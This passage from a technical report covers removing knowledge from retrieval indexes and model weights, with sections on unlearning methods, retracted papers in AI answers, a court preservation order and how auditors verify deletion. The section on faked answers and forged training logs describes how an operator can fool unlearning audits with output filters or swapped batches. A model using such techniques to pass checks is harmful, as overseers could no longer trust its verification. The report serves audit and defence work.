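With retrieval off, the model gave the deleted answer in 14 of the 12,228 tests, or 0.11%. The table shows how often it was right with retrieval on.

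| Database | Right when intact (%) | Right after deletion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | about 46 | 0.7 |
| Plain facts | about 33 | 3.7 |
| Facts stored only under aliases | about 33 | 6.2 |
| Facts plus near misses with different answers | about 46 | 7.2 |
| Facts plus paraphrases with the same answer | about 33 | 13.6 |

The capital of the United States is an example of this. With the database intact, a lookup can return the entry "United States, capital, Washington, D.C." In the version with paraphrases, the closest entry left after the deletion was "Government of United States, seat of government, Washington, D.C.", and the model still answered correctly. With retrieval off, the model failed on all but two of the 1,080 questions used with that database. If it failed on this one too, L is 0 and R is 1, so the fact came from a neighbouring entry.

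In the version with near misses, the closest remaining entry was "United States, largest city, New York City", and the model answered "New York City". Both measures were then 0, which counts as successful forgetting, but the user got a false answer.

The wording of the question made little difference. Averaged over all the databases, the model still gave between 6.1% and 9.9% of the deleted facts, depending on which of the six styles was used. The entries left in the database mattered much more, and Raeesi and Roed conclude that the success of a deletion depends mainly on the database administrator.

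The 0.11% figure probably understates how much knowledge the weights hold, because a reply counted only if it matched the stored answer exactly. With retrieval off, none of the replies to one style of question about countries matched, but on average they contained 18% of the words in the right answers. Many of those answers are only a word or two long, so some of the replies must have included the right answer. The database-off results in the earlier table also suggest that the weights hold more knowledge.

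The 13.6% is an average over three very different databases. In this version, the model could answer almost nothing about politicians even before any deletion, so that database could not reveal a failure. Excluding it would raise the average to about 21%. For direct questions about countries, the figure was 45.6%. However, the audit's software returned the closest entry even when it was a poor match, and a stricter setting might have prevented some of these answers.

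The 0.7% for the model's own database is encouraging, but it is based on only 100 of the database's 54.6 million entries. Raeesi and Roed suggest deleting every entry within a certain similarity of the target. The cutoff would be hard to set, since one loose enough to delete entries about the seat of government might also delete entries about the largest city.

### Using the audit on an ordinary index

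The operator of an ordinary RAG system can run the same test. The company with the accident report would write a set of questions about the injured employee and ask them with the report in the index, with it removed, and with retrieval off. The company can run the test before it deletes anything by temporarily blocking the report instead of removing it.

Tavakoli and Sanderson (2026), in *Deletion Isn’t Enough*, explain why the questions should be about the fact rather than the document. A duty not to disclose something usually covers a statement, such as who was injured, but RAG systems enforce it by removing records. A system can therefore remove the required records and still give the fact in an answer.

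If the assistant named the employee while the report was in the index, the other two conditions indicate where any remaining knowledge is.

| Report removed, retrieval on | Retrieval off | Likely source | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names her | Doesn't | Another passage | Read the retrieved passages and remove the one responsible |
| Names her | Names her | The weights, and perhaps a passage too | Check the passages, then unlearn or suppress |
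| Doesn't | Names her | The weights, which retrieval or an instruction is overriding | Treat the removal from the weights as unfinished |
| Doesn't | Doesn't | None that these questions can find | Reword the questions and repeat |

The company should make two changes to the original procedure. When retrieval is off, it has to remove any instruction to answer only from retrieved passages, because otherwise the model may decline to answer even if its weights hold the fact. It should also count any reply that identifies the employee, not just exact matches. An ordinary model will usually do worse than a limited memory model in the third condition, because its training didn't discourage it from memorising facts.

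### A separate store for legally risky text

SILO, a design that Min, Gururangan and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps whole documents, rather than single facts, separate from the model's weights. The developer leaves legally risky text, such as copyrighted books, out of the training data and puts it in a datastore that the model searches when it answers. If an author objects, the developer can delete her book from the datastore without retraining the model.

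The loss in capability seems modest. According to Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, an earlier version of their paper, SILO showed that a model can leave out some sources and still predict text competitively if retrieval works well. This is weaker evidence about tasks that need a deep grasp of the missing books.

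The main engineering job is to sort the training data by legal status. This has to be done correctly before training, because any protected text mislabeled as free to use will be trained into the weights. Even careful sorting would miss some copies of protected text, such as song lyrics quoted in a restaurant review. SILO also suits copyrighted material better than hazardous material, because the datastore can supply its contents word for word until someone deletes them.

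### Confining knowledge to a removable module

Gradient routing leaves the unwanted knowledge in the training data but controls which weights learn it. *Gradient Routing*, a talk on the website of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of confining a model's knowledge of trees to a few chosen weights. When the training text contains a word like "tree" or "forest", the software adjusts only those weights. The developer can later delete them.

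The original version wasted a lot of computation. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) found that the fully trained model predicted text only about as well as a model trained on lightly filtered data did 20% of the way through training.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed a version called GRAM for dangerous subjects with legitimate uses. They added a small module for each subject to every layer, alongside a large core. The output of a layer is:

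h_out = Σ_i m_i · E_i(h_in)

E_1 is the core and the other E_i are the modules. The switch m_i is 1 if E_i is on and 0 if it is off, and the core is always on. When the model trains on a virology paper, the core and the virology module both process it, but the paper always updates the module and only sometimes updates the core. After training, the operator can switch the virology module on for a vaccine laboratory and off for everyone else.

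In the most realistic experiment, a model with 800 million weights had modules for virology, computer security, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Turning a module off removed its subject and preserved everything else about as well as training a model without that subject. Filtering the training data would require five training runs to produce the five combinations of subjects tested, while GRAM needed one. Each active module made the affected part of the network about 10% larger.

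GRAM did better than filtering when half of the training data had no labels. On the subjects it was supposed to lack, GRAM performed as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while a filtered model performed as well as one 85% of the way through. A filter lets unlabelled virology papers into the training data, where any weight can learn from them. In GRAM, the virology module seems to absorb much of what they contain. A model improves at predicting virology papers partly by learning ordinary English, so GRAM may retain less virology than the 60% figure suggests.

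However, switching a module off is not exact unlearning. In the 800-million-weight model, about half of the batches of virology text also updated the core. The researchers' relearning test was also mild, using about half a million tokens, compared with the 305 million that O'Brien and colleagues used against their filtered models.

A simpler design did about as well as GRAM when all the data had labels. The researchers trained a model without the four subjects, froze it, and trained a separate LoRA adapter on each subject. Discarding an adapter restores the earlier model exactly, so it removes a subject more cleanly than GRAM does. The adapters worked less well when several were active at once.

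Modules and adapters require the developer to choose the subjects before training. A removal request that an employee makes years later would not match any of those subjects, so this approach suits virology much better than personal data. Subjects that overlap heavily with useful knowledge may be impossible to separate from it.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries to confine hazardous knowledge that a model already has to parts that can be removed. It uses mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Further training on hazardous text updates only the routers and the experts chosen for removal. During training on ordinary text, those experts are blocked, so the remaining experts adapt to working without them, and the hazardous knowledge in the remaining experts fades. The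 shared weights stay frozen throughout, so any hazardous knowledge in them presumably remains.

Roland and colleagues tested GRAM on models with up to 5 billion weights, and its results stayed close to those of filtering as the models grew. They ran each of the largest sizes only once and measured how well the models predicted text, not what a user could do with them. They also don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) used gradient routing to fine-tune a model with 32 billion weights, but did so to remove bad behaviour, which may be easier or harder to confine than knowledge.

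Putting GRAM into a commercial model would take considerable engineering work, and Roland and colleagues acknowledge that leading developers may prefer to avoid the added complexity. Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, says it has not used the method in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

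## Reversing a removal

Some removals turn out to be mistakes. In 2011 the publisher now called Springer Nature retracted two papers by the physicist Max Planck, citing a copyright violation. Years later Yves Gingras, a historian in Montreal, noticed them on a list of Nobel laureates with retractions and wrote an article about the puzzling retractions. On 6 July 2026 the publisher reinstated both papers and blamed human error, according to The Scientist's *Max Planck's Previously Retracted Papers Get Reinstated*. The website that keeps the list then removed Planck, as Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) reported.

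Planck's papers are a case where reversal was wanted. An unwanted reversal brings back something that should have stayed removed, such as a home address. Both kinds depend on whether a copy survives and who can access it. Keeping a copy can therefore be a sensible precaution for some requests, but it can break a promise to delete the material in others. The operator has to decide which applies when it approves the removal, because the copy may be gone afterwards.

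| Removal | Reason to reverse it | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Article taken down after a complaint | The complaint fails, or an appeal succeeds | The full text, blocked from searches, until the time for appeals has passed |
| Retracted paper | The journal reinstates it | The paper and the retraction notice |
| Personal data under an erasure request | The request was forged or named the wrong person | Nothing readable after a short checking period |
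| Hazardous document | A filter flagged a harmless paper | The identifier and the reason, with the text under tight access control if anyone needs it |

### Putting a document back in an index

To reverse a block or a soft deletion, the operator only has to clear the mark on the document. Once the database has purged the marked document, the operator needs an older copy to restore it. A version history stores each earlier state of a document, so the operator can undo a redaction without changing anything else.

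A snapshot stores the whole index at one moment. Restoring Monday's snapshot on Friday to recover one article also discards everything added since Monday and brings back everything else deleted since then. It is safer to open the snapshot on an isolated machine and copy out only that article.

A retention window limits how long such copies last. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) describes a typical one, in which a deleted chat disappears from the user's account immediately and from the company's systems within 30 days, with exceptions for legal and security reasons. If the window is shorter than the appeals process, the copy may be deleted before an appeal succeeds, but a longer window gives thieves more time to find it.

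After recovering the file, the operator has to delete the article's tombstone, or the software will reject the article. The operator also has to restore the access labels, clear any cached answers written while the article was missing, and compute new embeddings if the embedding model has changed, because embeddings from different models are not comparable. If the operator destroyed the encryption key, they have to get the article from someone else, which is easy for Planck's papers but probably impossible for a private letter.

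### Going back to earlier weights

Weights have no version history for single facts, but an operator can save a checkpoint, a full copy of the weights, before each removal and reload it if the removal was a mistake. This restores the old model exactly, and storing a few checkpoints costs little. The main difficulty is that the checkpoint still contains the removed knowledge, so a company that keeps one still possesses what it took out of the deployed model.

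Undoing one removal among many is harder. Suppose an operator has carried out 100 removals in a row, each starting from the weights that the previous one produced:

θ_k = U(θ_{k−1}, r_k)

Suppose an operator has carried out 100 removals, each starting from the weights the previous one produced, and then learns that request 40 was a mistake. Loading the weights saved after removal 39 undoes it, but also undoes the 60 later removals, and the operator must repeat all of them before anyone uses the model. That requires the forget sets for those removals, many of which contain the text that people asked the operator to erase. Subtracting the change made by removal 40 would not work reliably, because every later update started from weights that included that change.

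Replaying the training, as in *Unlearning at Scale* (2025), would avoid the chain. The operator could rerun the training with 99 exclusions instead of 100, if it still had the data and could afford the compute.

Adapters make removals reversible with less compute. If each removal is a separate LoRA adapter on top of frozen weights, detaching the adapter undoes that removal and no other. But adapters can interfere with one another when many are active, and the frozen weights still contain the removed material, so the adapters only suppress it. A cleaner arrangement is to store the disputed material itself in an adapter, which the operator can detach to remove the material and reattach to restore it.

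Nobody can recall published weights. A developer that removed too much before publishing can fix the mistake with a second release. If it removed too little, the files containing the knowledge it missed stay on other people's computers even after it releases a corrected version.

### How easily unlearning comes undone

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, classify forgetting by whether it is reversible and whether it is catastrophic. It is reversible if brief further training nearly restores the model's accuracy on the forgotten text, and catastrophic if accuracy on the retained text collapses too. The researchers made Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion weights, forget computer code and research paper abstracts in a series of requests, then briefly fine-tuned it on the forgotten text. Before unlearning, its accuracy was 78.9% on the text to forget and 65.5% on the text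 to retain. The table gives the percentages afterwards. The learning rate sets the size of each weight update.

| Method, learning rate and requests | Forgotten text, unlearned | Forgotten text, relearned | Retained text, unlearned | Retained text, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, low, 100 | 9.1 | 80.0 | 6.2 | 65.0 |
| NPO, low, 100 | 51.0 | 82.7 | 52.3 | 65.5 |
| Gradient ascent, high, 6 | 36.3 | 70.5 | 36.1 | 58.7 |
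| NPO, high, 100 | 37.8 | 57.0 | 37.9 | 45.6 |
| Gradient ascent, high, 100 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.8 |

The model in the first row looks destroyed, yet it recovered almost completely. Some of the recovery on the forgotten text may be new learning, because the fine-tuning used that text. The retained text is better evidence because it was not in the fine-tuning data. Accuracy on it still rose from 6.2% to 65.0%, so most of that ability must have survived in the weights.

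The removal in the last row is irreversible only because it ruined the model. In the main experiments, the researchers never saw a model permanently lose the forgotten text while keeping the rest of its knowledge. As little as 10% of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

They came closer with a method that updates only the most influential weights. After 50 requests, accuracy on the forgotten text fell to 37.8%, and fine-tuning on some of the retained text raised it only to 46.9%. In a variant with a higher learning rate, fine-tuning on unrelated text raised accuracy on the forgotten text from 27.8% to 31.5%. They call this "seemingly irreversible", and "seemingly" is justified because these tests did not use any of the forgotten text for relearning, which had been the most effective material. Accuracy on the retained text also fell, by about 10 points with the first version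 and 14 with the variant.

Relearning is a poor substitute for restoring a checkpoint when an operator wants to undo a removal, because it requires the removed text and produces a somewhat different model. It may also fail, which can be predicted from how far the model's activations on the forgotten text have moved from their original positions. The average distance was about 10 to 12 in the gradient-ascent runs that recovered and about 133 in the run that did not.

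### Retracted papers in models and search tools

A journal that retracts a paper usually leaves it online with a notice. The Retraction Watch database had over 64,000 retractions in May 2026. Retracted findings are not always false. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, tallied the reasons in about 12,700 notices, which often gave more than one. Errors or unreliable results appeared in 27%, plagiarism in 11% and duplicate publication in 10%, and a plagiarised finding may still be correct.

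Models often learn a retracted paper's findings without learning that it was retracted. Gracia estimates that peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training models, contains about 12,200 retracted papers. For 79% of a sample of these papers, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction.

This fits what models say when they have no search tool. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three models about 161 high-profile retracted papers. In 82% to 88% of cases, they wrongly said the paper had not been retracted. When they were right, the reasons they gave were often wrong. The opposite error was rare, with at most 55 false claims of retraction among 34,070 sound papers.

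Models seldom mention retractions unprompted. Thelwall, Lehtisaari and Katsirea (2025), in *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?*, had GPT-4o-mini assess 217 retracted or otherwise doubtful papers 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error.

Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, described the conclusions of 93 retracted stem-cell papers and asked three chatbots which study had reached each one. ChatGPT-4o used the retracted papers in 74 answers and recognised a retraction in 46. Grok 3 used them in 69 and recognised a retraction in 32. DeepSeek invented a reference in 82 answers and used a retracted paper in only one, so its low count is not evidence of caution.

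Tools built for searching the literature did no better. In mid-2025, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested the free versions of nine tools on 15 retracted papers (*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, 2026). For each paper, they asked for an overview of the topic, relevant articles, a summary of the paper, whether it was retracted, and why. The last three tools in the table are the ones built for searching the literature.

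| Tool | Papers with all five answers right | Papers that appeared in overviews without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |

The scoring was strict in counting "heavily criticized" as wrong, but generous in giving a tool credit for leaving out a paper it had failed to find. With only 15 papers, small differences between tools mean little. All these models are now old, and a current assistant that looks up each paper's status could avoid most of the errors.

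### Whether removing a falsehood restores the truth

If an operator removes a false finding from the weights, the model might return to what it would otherwise have said, or it might become unable to answer. Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *RESTOR* with 1,051 facts about 50 famous people. They trained a model on 3,000 passages of false statements, for example that Nelson Mandela was born in the United States. Each false fact appeared about 60 times. They then applied unlearning methods to the false passages, without supplying the correct facts, and asked the model about the facts again.

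Gradient ascent and KL minimisation removed the false answers but were poor at restoring the true ones. NPO restored the true answers in most cases, but did worse on facts that the model had not reliably got right in the first place. Restoration was also harder when the false statements were mixed with unrelated material, so an operator should cut the forget set down to the false statements.

The experiment favours restoration because the model learned the truth before the falsehood. The training on the falsehood also used a LoRA adapter, so in this artificial case detaching the adapter would have restored the original model at once. With a retracted study of a new drug, there may be no earlier correct answer to return to, and unlearning can't produce the most accurate reply, which is that the study existed and the journal withdrew it.

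### Deleting a retracted paper or labelling it

Deleting a retracted paper from an index stops the system from quoting it but also removes the best place to put a warning. If a user asks about the paper by name, the model has to answer from its weights, which probably contain the finding but not the retraction.

Labels in the context can work very well. Gracia showed five models the original and corrected versions of 59 passages of European Union law and asked which one applied. Without labels, the models chose the corrected version 53% of the time, and the four larger ones mostly picked whichever version came second. When each version carried its date and a label marking it as the original or the correction, those four chose correctly 99% to 100% of the time. The smallest model, Mistral 7B, chose correctly 65% of the time.

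This was an easy test, since the prompt stated that one version was a correction, and it used laws instead of papers. Gracia also co-founded a company that develops tools of this kind. The result is still encouraging for indexes, because a label on a retrieved passage ends up in the context, as the explanation did in the test. Every passage needs the label, because a search can return a paragraph from page nine without the notice on the first page.

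*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score that accepts labelling:

R = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / max(1, all papers cited as support)

An answer that relies on five papers, one of them retracted and not labelled as such, scores 0.8. It scores 1 if it includes a warning about the retraction, and discussing a retraction as history does not lower the score. An answer with no citations also scores 1, so usefulness and invented references need to be checked separately.

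Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that research tools should either exclude retracted papers by default or flag them clearly, while general chatbots should usually flag them, because people have good reasons to ask about them. Labelling a paper instead of removing it seems the better default for both, and it is easier to reverse, since reinstating the paper then means editing one field. The case for deletion is stronger when the text itself is the problem, as with a patient's details or a dangerous method.

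Neither approach covers papers that users supply. Aaron Tay points out in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)* that a user may upload a PDF of a retracted paper. If the PDF was downloaded before the retraction, it may lack a retraction notice, so the system would have to identify the paper and look up its status.

### When a court orders deleted data kept

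An operator can also lose the right to delete. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over the use of its articles, and other news organisations joined the case. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's conversation logs as evidence, including those OpenAI was deleting.

On 13 May 2025, magistrate judge Ona T. Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to preserve and set apart all output logs that it would otherwise delete, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*. The order applied even when a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it. OpenAI objected that it already held tens of billions of conversations, so the deleted ones would add nothing. Three days later Wang refused to lift the order. She had earlier suggested that a user might get around the plaintiff newspaper's paywall with ChatGPT, hear about the lawsuit and delete the evidence. If such users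 exist, the deleted chats differ from the remaining ones, and a sample of the remaining ones would be misleading.

A deleted chat therefore disappeared from the user's account but stayed in storage. OpenAI said it kept these chats in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. The order did not affect business customers whose contracts prevented the company from storing their data.

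OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted logs ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, so chats that users elsewhere deleted that summer might still exist. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to 89 listed web domains.

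The dispute over evidence continued in March 2026, when Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million output logs that predated its filter against reciting protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July the news organisations asked for sanctions, accusing the company of hiding and destroying evidence (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). The accusation covered the deleted conversations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*.

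## What an auditor can verify

The employee who wanted her accident report removed has only the company's word that it is gone. An outside auditor could check, but what they can conclude depends on what the company lets them see.

| Access | What the auditor can claim about the index | What the auditor can claim about the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | The assistant did not reveal the material in these tests | The same, if the auditor can switch retrieval off |
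| Retrieval logs | Searches for these questions fetched no passage containing it | A right answer with no relevant passage in the log probably came from the weights |
| Storage inspection | The inspected files, caches and backups do not contain it | Which model files the operator still keeps, but not what they hold |
| Weights | Nothing | Particular attempts to recover it failed |
| Training records | Whether the training files include another copy to trace | The documented training run left it out |

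An auditor who can only query the assistant can't tell whether a report was deleted or the assistant found it and declined to discuss it. Retrieval logs show which happened, because they list the passages fetched for each question. The auditor should ask the questions personally and read the log immediately, since an operator could edit an old one. Inspecting storage can reveal soft-deleted records, but only in locations listed in the inventory of copies. The auditor needs access to the weights to test whether fine-tuning or compressing the model brings the knowledge back.

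### Faked answers and changed activations

A dishonest operator can pass a query-only audit by changing the replies and leaving the knowledge in place. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, faked forgetting in image classifiers in two ways. To fake forgetting a whole category, they retrained only the final layer, which turns the model's activations into an answer. To fake forgetting particular pictures, they left the model unchanged and added a filter that recognised those pictures and returned answers borrowed from pictures outside the training data. Verification methods that examine only outputs accepted 97.0% of the category fakes and 97.7% of the picture fakes on average. A company could similarly add a filter that recognises questions an auditor is likely to ask and changes the replies.

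An alternative test requires access to the model's activations. The auditor runs the original and changed models on the data to be removed and on similar data that should remain. Four measures compare the activations, including how far each picture's activations have moved and whether the picture still has the same neighbours. The auditor accepts the removal if at least two measures changed more for the unwanted data than chance would explain. The test gave the right verdict for 98.9% of requests to remove categories and 94.9% of requests to remove pictures, and it rejected over 99% of fake removals.

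These fakes were easy to reject because, by design, they left the activations before the final layer unchanged. The method might well pass a model that had undergone real unlearning but still held the knowledge. Shone and Dunlap found language models in which unlearning had shifted the activations on security questions but left the answers in the weights. Zhou and colleagues also assume that the auditor receives the same model the public uses.

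For language models, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose a measure that the operator computes from the original weights θ and the new weights θ′:

G(x, y) = average over the tokens of y of [log P_θ(y_t) − log P_θ′(y_t)]

Here y_t is one token of the answer y to question x, and each probability is conditioned on the question and the earlier tokens. If G is large for the requested data and near zero for everything else, the operator has evidence that it changed the model in the right place. Tiwary and colleagues tested eleven unlearning methods on the fictional authors in TOFU. None met this criterion while also forgetting well, preserving other knowledge and preventing outsiders from telling what had been removed.

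Where G is too small, the remedy is to train the model to increase it until each unwanted token is on average about 400 times less probable than before. This weakens G as evidence, because a score that the operator has trained the model to achieve is poor proof of anything else. In the second stage, the original model drafts every answer and the software rejects drafts that the measure flags. Because the original weights stay in service, the method only suppresses the knowledge, even though it gives auditors a score.

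### The argument that weights cannot prove unlearning

Even complete access to the weights may not settle whether a model trained on a particular record. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that the same weights can arise with or without it:

1. Training software updates the weights in small steps. Each step uses the average update from a batch of examples.
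2. Two different batches can produce almost the same average.
3. An auditor who recomputes a step from the training log has to tolerate a small error, because different hardware rounds numbers differently.
4. The model's owner can therefore go through the log and replace every batch that contains the record with a similar batch that doesn't. If the errors are small enough, the altered log passes, and the weights have not changed at all.
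5. The same weights now have two acceptable histories, one with the record and one without it. Neither the weights nor the log can show which is true.

The second premise rests on a standard result about averages. If single examples produce updates with mean μ and total variance σ², then for a batch of b examples with average update g:

P(‖g − μ‖ ≥ ε) ≤ σ² / (bε²)

Two batches that are both within ε of the mean are within 2ε of each other. Making the batches ten times larger makes the bound on the chance that a batch falls more than ε from the mean ten times smaller, so large batches are easier to swap.

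Using a small network that reads handwritten digits, Thudi and colleagues looked for batches that could replace a training batch containing an unwanted image. They drew random batches without the image and kept the one whose update came closest to the original batch's update. With batches of 1,000 images, the error in matching the original update was about one millionth. It stayed below one ten-thousandth when they drew replacements from only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images, which suggests that a model's owner could falsely claim to have removed most of the dataset.

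A model's owner can fake a training log more easily than a thief who has stolen only the finished model. The thief would have to invent every step, while the owner has the real log and needs to alter only the steps that used the record.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that the only auditable claim an operator can make is that it ran a particular procedure designed for outside scrutiny. This undermines definitions that call a model unlearned because its weights are close to those of a retrained one. Under such a definition, an operator with a suitable set of replacement batches could claim to have unlearned the data without changing the model.

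### Objections and a stronger attack

The main objection is that the forgeries are too inaccurate. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured how much recomputed training steps differ because of hardware and software. The errors in forged steps were often several orders of magnitude larger, so an auditor who set the tolerance at the level of that normal variation would catch them.

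Suliman and colleagues also report a stricter proposal from Baluta and colleagues, who would accept no error at all, since computer arithmetic gives the same result when repeated under identical conditions. An auditor can apply this standard only with the original hardware and software. To forge a step with no error, the owner would need a valid set of images that gives exactly the right update. Many combinations of numbers would give that update, but Suliman and colleagues suspect that finding one that is also a valid set of images is computationally infeasible, even for simple models.

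The strongest form of the proof also assumes that the owner can collect unlimited data and make the batches as large as necessary. Handwritten digits are also close substitutes for each other, whereas a report about one person's accident may have no substitute. Thudi and colleagues acknowledge that some verification schemes might defeat their attack, and that they have shown only that forgeries exist, not what they look like in general.

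*Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows how a dishonest model owner can avoid the objection about errors. The owner retrains the model without the record, but chooses each batch to imitate the update that the record would have produced, for example by replacing an unwanted picture with the most similar one in the same category. Every step in the log is real, so an auditor who recomputes it finds no forgery, but the new model still retains information from the removed data.

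This attack also defeats checks in which people plant mislabelled examples in their own data, request removal and test whether the model still repeats the false labels. The attack depends on the model owner's freedom to choose the batches, so an obvious defence is for the auditor to supply the random numbers that determine them.

The argument concerns a model's history, but some people care more about what the model can do. If the assistant names the injured employee in a test where it could not have guessed her name, the removal has failed, whatever the log contains. An auditor can therefore use weights and answers to disprove unlearning, but not to prove it. A government worried about virus design may accept a model if every serious attempt to extract that knowledge fails, even when nobody can establish which papers the model trained on.

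### Auditing the procedure

An audit of the procedure has two parts: whether the algorithm removes a record's influence, and whether the operator actually ran it.

Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, address the first. Some algorithms come with a guarantee that, for any set S of possible models:

P(unlearned model is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(retrained model is in S)

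The same must hold with the two models swapped. If ε is 0, nobody can tell the models apart, and at 0.1 the probabilities differ by at most about 11%.

The auditor repeatedly trains a model on a random half of some candidate batches, has the algorithm remove that half, and then uses the unlearned model to guess which batches were in it. Random guesses would be right half the time, and accuracy above that puts a lower limit on ε.

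In tests on images and Shakespeare's text, algorithms with proven guarantees produced very small limits. For methods without guarantees, including gradient ascent on the forget set, the limit often exceeded 50, which is too high to guarantee anything because e^50 is about 5 × 10^21. A high limit shows that an informed observer could detect the removed data's influence, but not necessarily that anyone could extract the data. Even with a low limit, the algorithm may not work, because a cleverer auditor might guess better. The repeated training runs would also be extremely expensive for a large language model.

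Cryptography can help an auditor verify that the operator ran the unlearning algorithm. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation was correct without revealing the data behind it. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) describes a protocol in which the operator first proves that the model was trained on a dataset D. After a request to remove record d, the operator proves that it ran the unlearning algorithm correctly and that d is not in the new dataset D′. The paper demonstrates the protocol with three unlearning techniques on regression models and neural networks.

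The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. According to *Verifiable Unlearning on Edge* (2025), proving even moderate-scale training takes orders of magnitude more computation than proving that a model produced a given answer. *ZK-APEX* (2025) calls proofs of full retraining impractical and notes that they remain vulnerable to selective choice of batches. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes defences against two forms of this selection.

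Even a more efficient proof would show only that the exact record d is not in D′. If the training files include a second version of the accident report with one comma changed, the proof is valid and the model still learns the employee's name.

### What a signed deletion record proves

For a retrieval index, an auditor can check a signed deletion record. Chakraborttii and colleagues' software encrypts the deleted embeddings, discards the encryption key, and then signs a record of the deletion. The signature shows that whoever holds the signing key issued the record and that nobody has altered it since. If the auditor trusts the software and its signing key, the record is good evidence that the software carried out these steps at the stated time.

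A signed deletion record is not evidence that no other copy exists. The record would still be valid if a database backup made before the deletion remained in storage, and such a backup gave an intruder text of exactly the same quality as the live files did. Faulty or dishonest software can also sign a record of a deletion that never happened.

A successful removal may also leave traces in what remains. In *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, Ramesh (2026) of Vy Labs studied a memory made of internal numbers that the model computes from a conversation. He modified the 4-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 3 so that the software tracked which numbers came from which exchange and could exclude them on request. He then compared the edited memory with an independent recalculation on the surviving numbers. Over 32 test prompts, the largest difference was less than a ten-thousandth of the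 permitted error.

An attack could still tell some edited memories from ones that had never stored the exchange, because the model had computed later entries while the exchange was present and it had influenced them. Rebuilding the memory from the conversation without the exchange avoids this, unless a later message repeats the information. A companion paper, *What a Deletion Certificate Covers, and Where It Expires* (2026), adds that a certificate for the memory's current state may not hold after new entries arrive. A deletion record therefore needs a date, a list of the stores it covers and a rule for when to test again.

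### What 300 clean answers show

If an auditor asks the assistant 300 questions about the accident and it never names the employee, the leak rate could still be above zero. Let p be the probability that a question of this kind produces a leak. The chance of 300 clean answers is (1 − p)^300. Setting that to 5% gives the highest leak rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

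If none of 300 test questions elicits the removed knowledge, the auditor can state with 95% confidence that the leak rate is below about 1%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of questions, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 questions with no leaks.

A limit of 1% may be too loose for a busy assistant. If the true leak rate were one in a thousand, an auditor who asked 300 questions would have a 74% chance of seeing no leaks, but 10,000 questions from users would produce about ten.

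The calculation assumes independent questions, drawn at random from a defined mix and asked in separate conversations under the assistant's normal settings. Three hundred rewordings of one question are closer to one test repeated many times. The limit applies only to that mix, so an auditor who tests with plain questions from colleagues learns little about what someone could extract by searching for the most effective wording or fine-tuning the model.

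Leaks that the grader misses loosen the limit further. If the grader recognises only 80% of them, the limit rises from 0.99% to 1.24%.

### Counting the tested paths

Questions cover only some of the ways the material might come back. Xu and colleagues propose two ratios for reporting how much of the list an audit has covered:

test coverage = Σ w_p z_p / Σ w_p

pass coverage = Σ w_p z_p b_p / Σ w_p

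Each path p is a way the system could reveal the material, and w_p is its weight. The value z_p is 1 if the auditor completed the tests for that path, and b_p is 1 if the path passed all of them. Each is 0 otherwise.

An audit of the company's assistant might list six equally weighted paths:

| Path | Tested | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Document search | Yes | Yes |
| Cached answers | Yes | Yes |
| Saved conversations | Yes | Yes |
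| Weights, with retrieval off | Yes | Yes |
| Restored backup | Yes | No |
| Copy on the search supplier's server | No | Unknown |

Test coverage is 5/6, or 0.83, and pass coverage is 4/6, or 0.67. Neither ratio is the probability that the removal worked, since one serious failure is enough to expose the report and paths missing from the list aren't counted.

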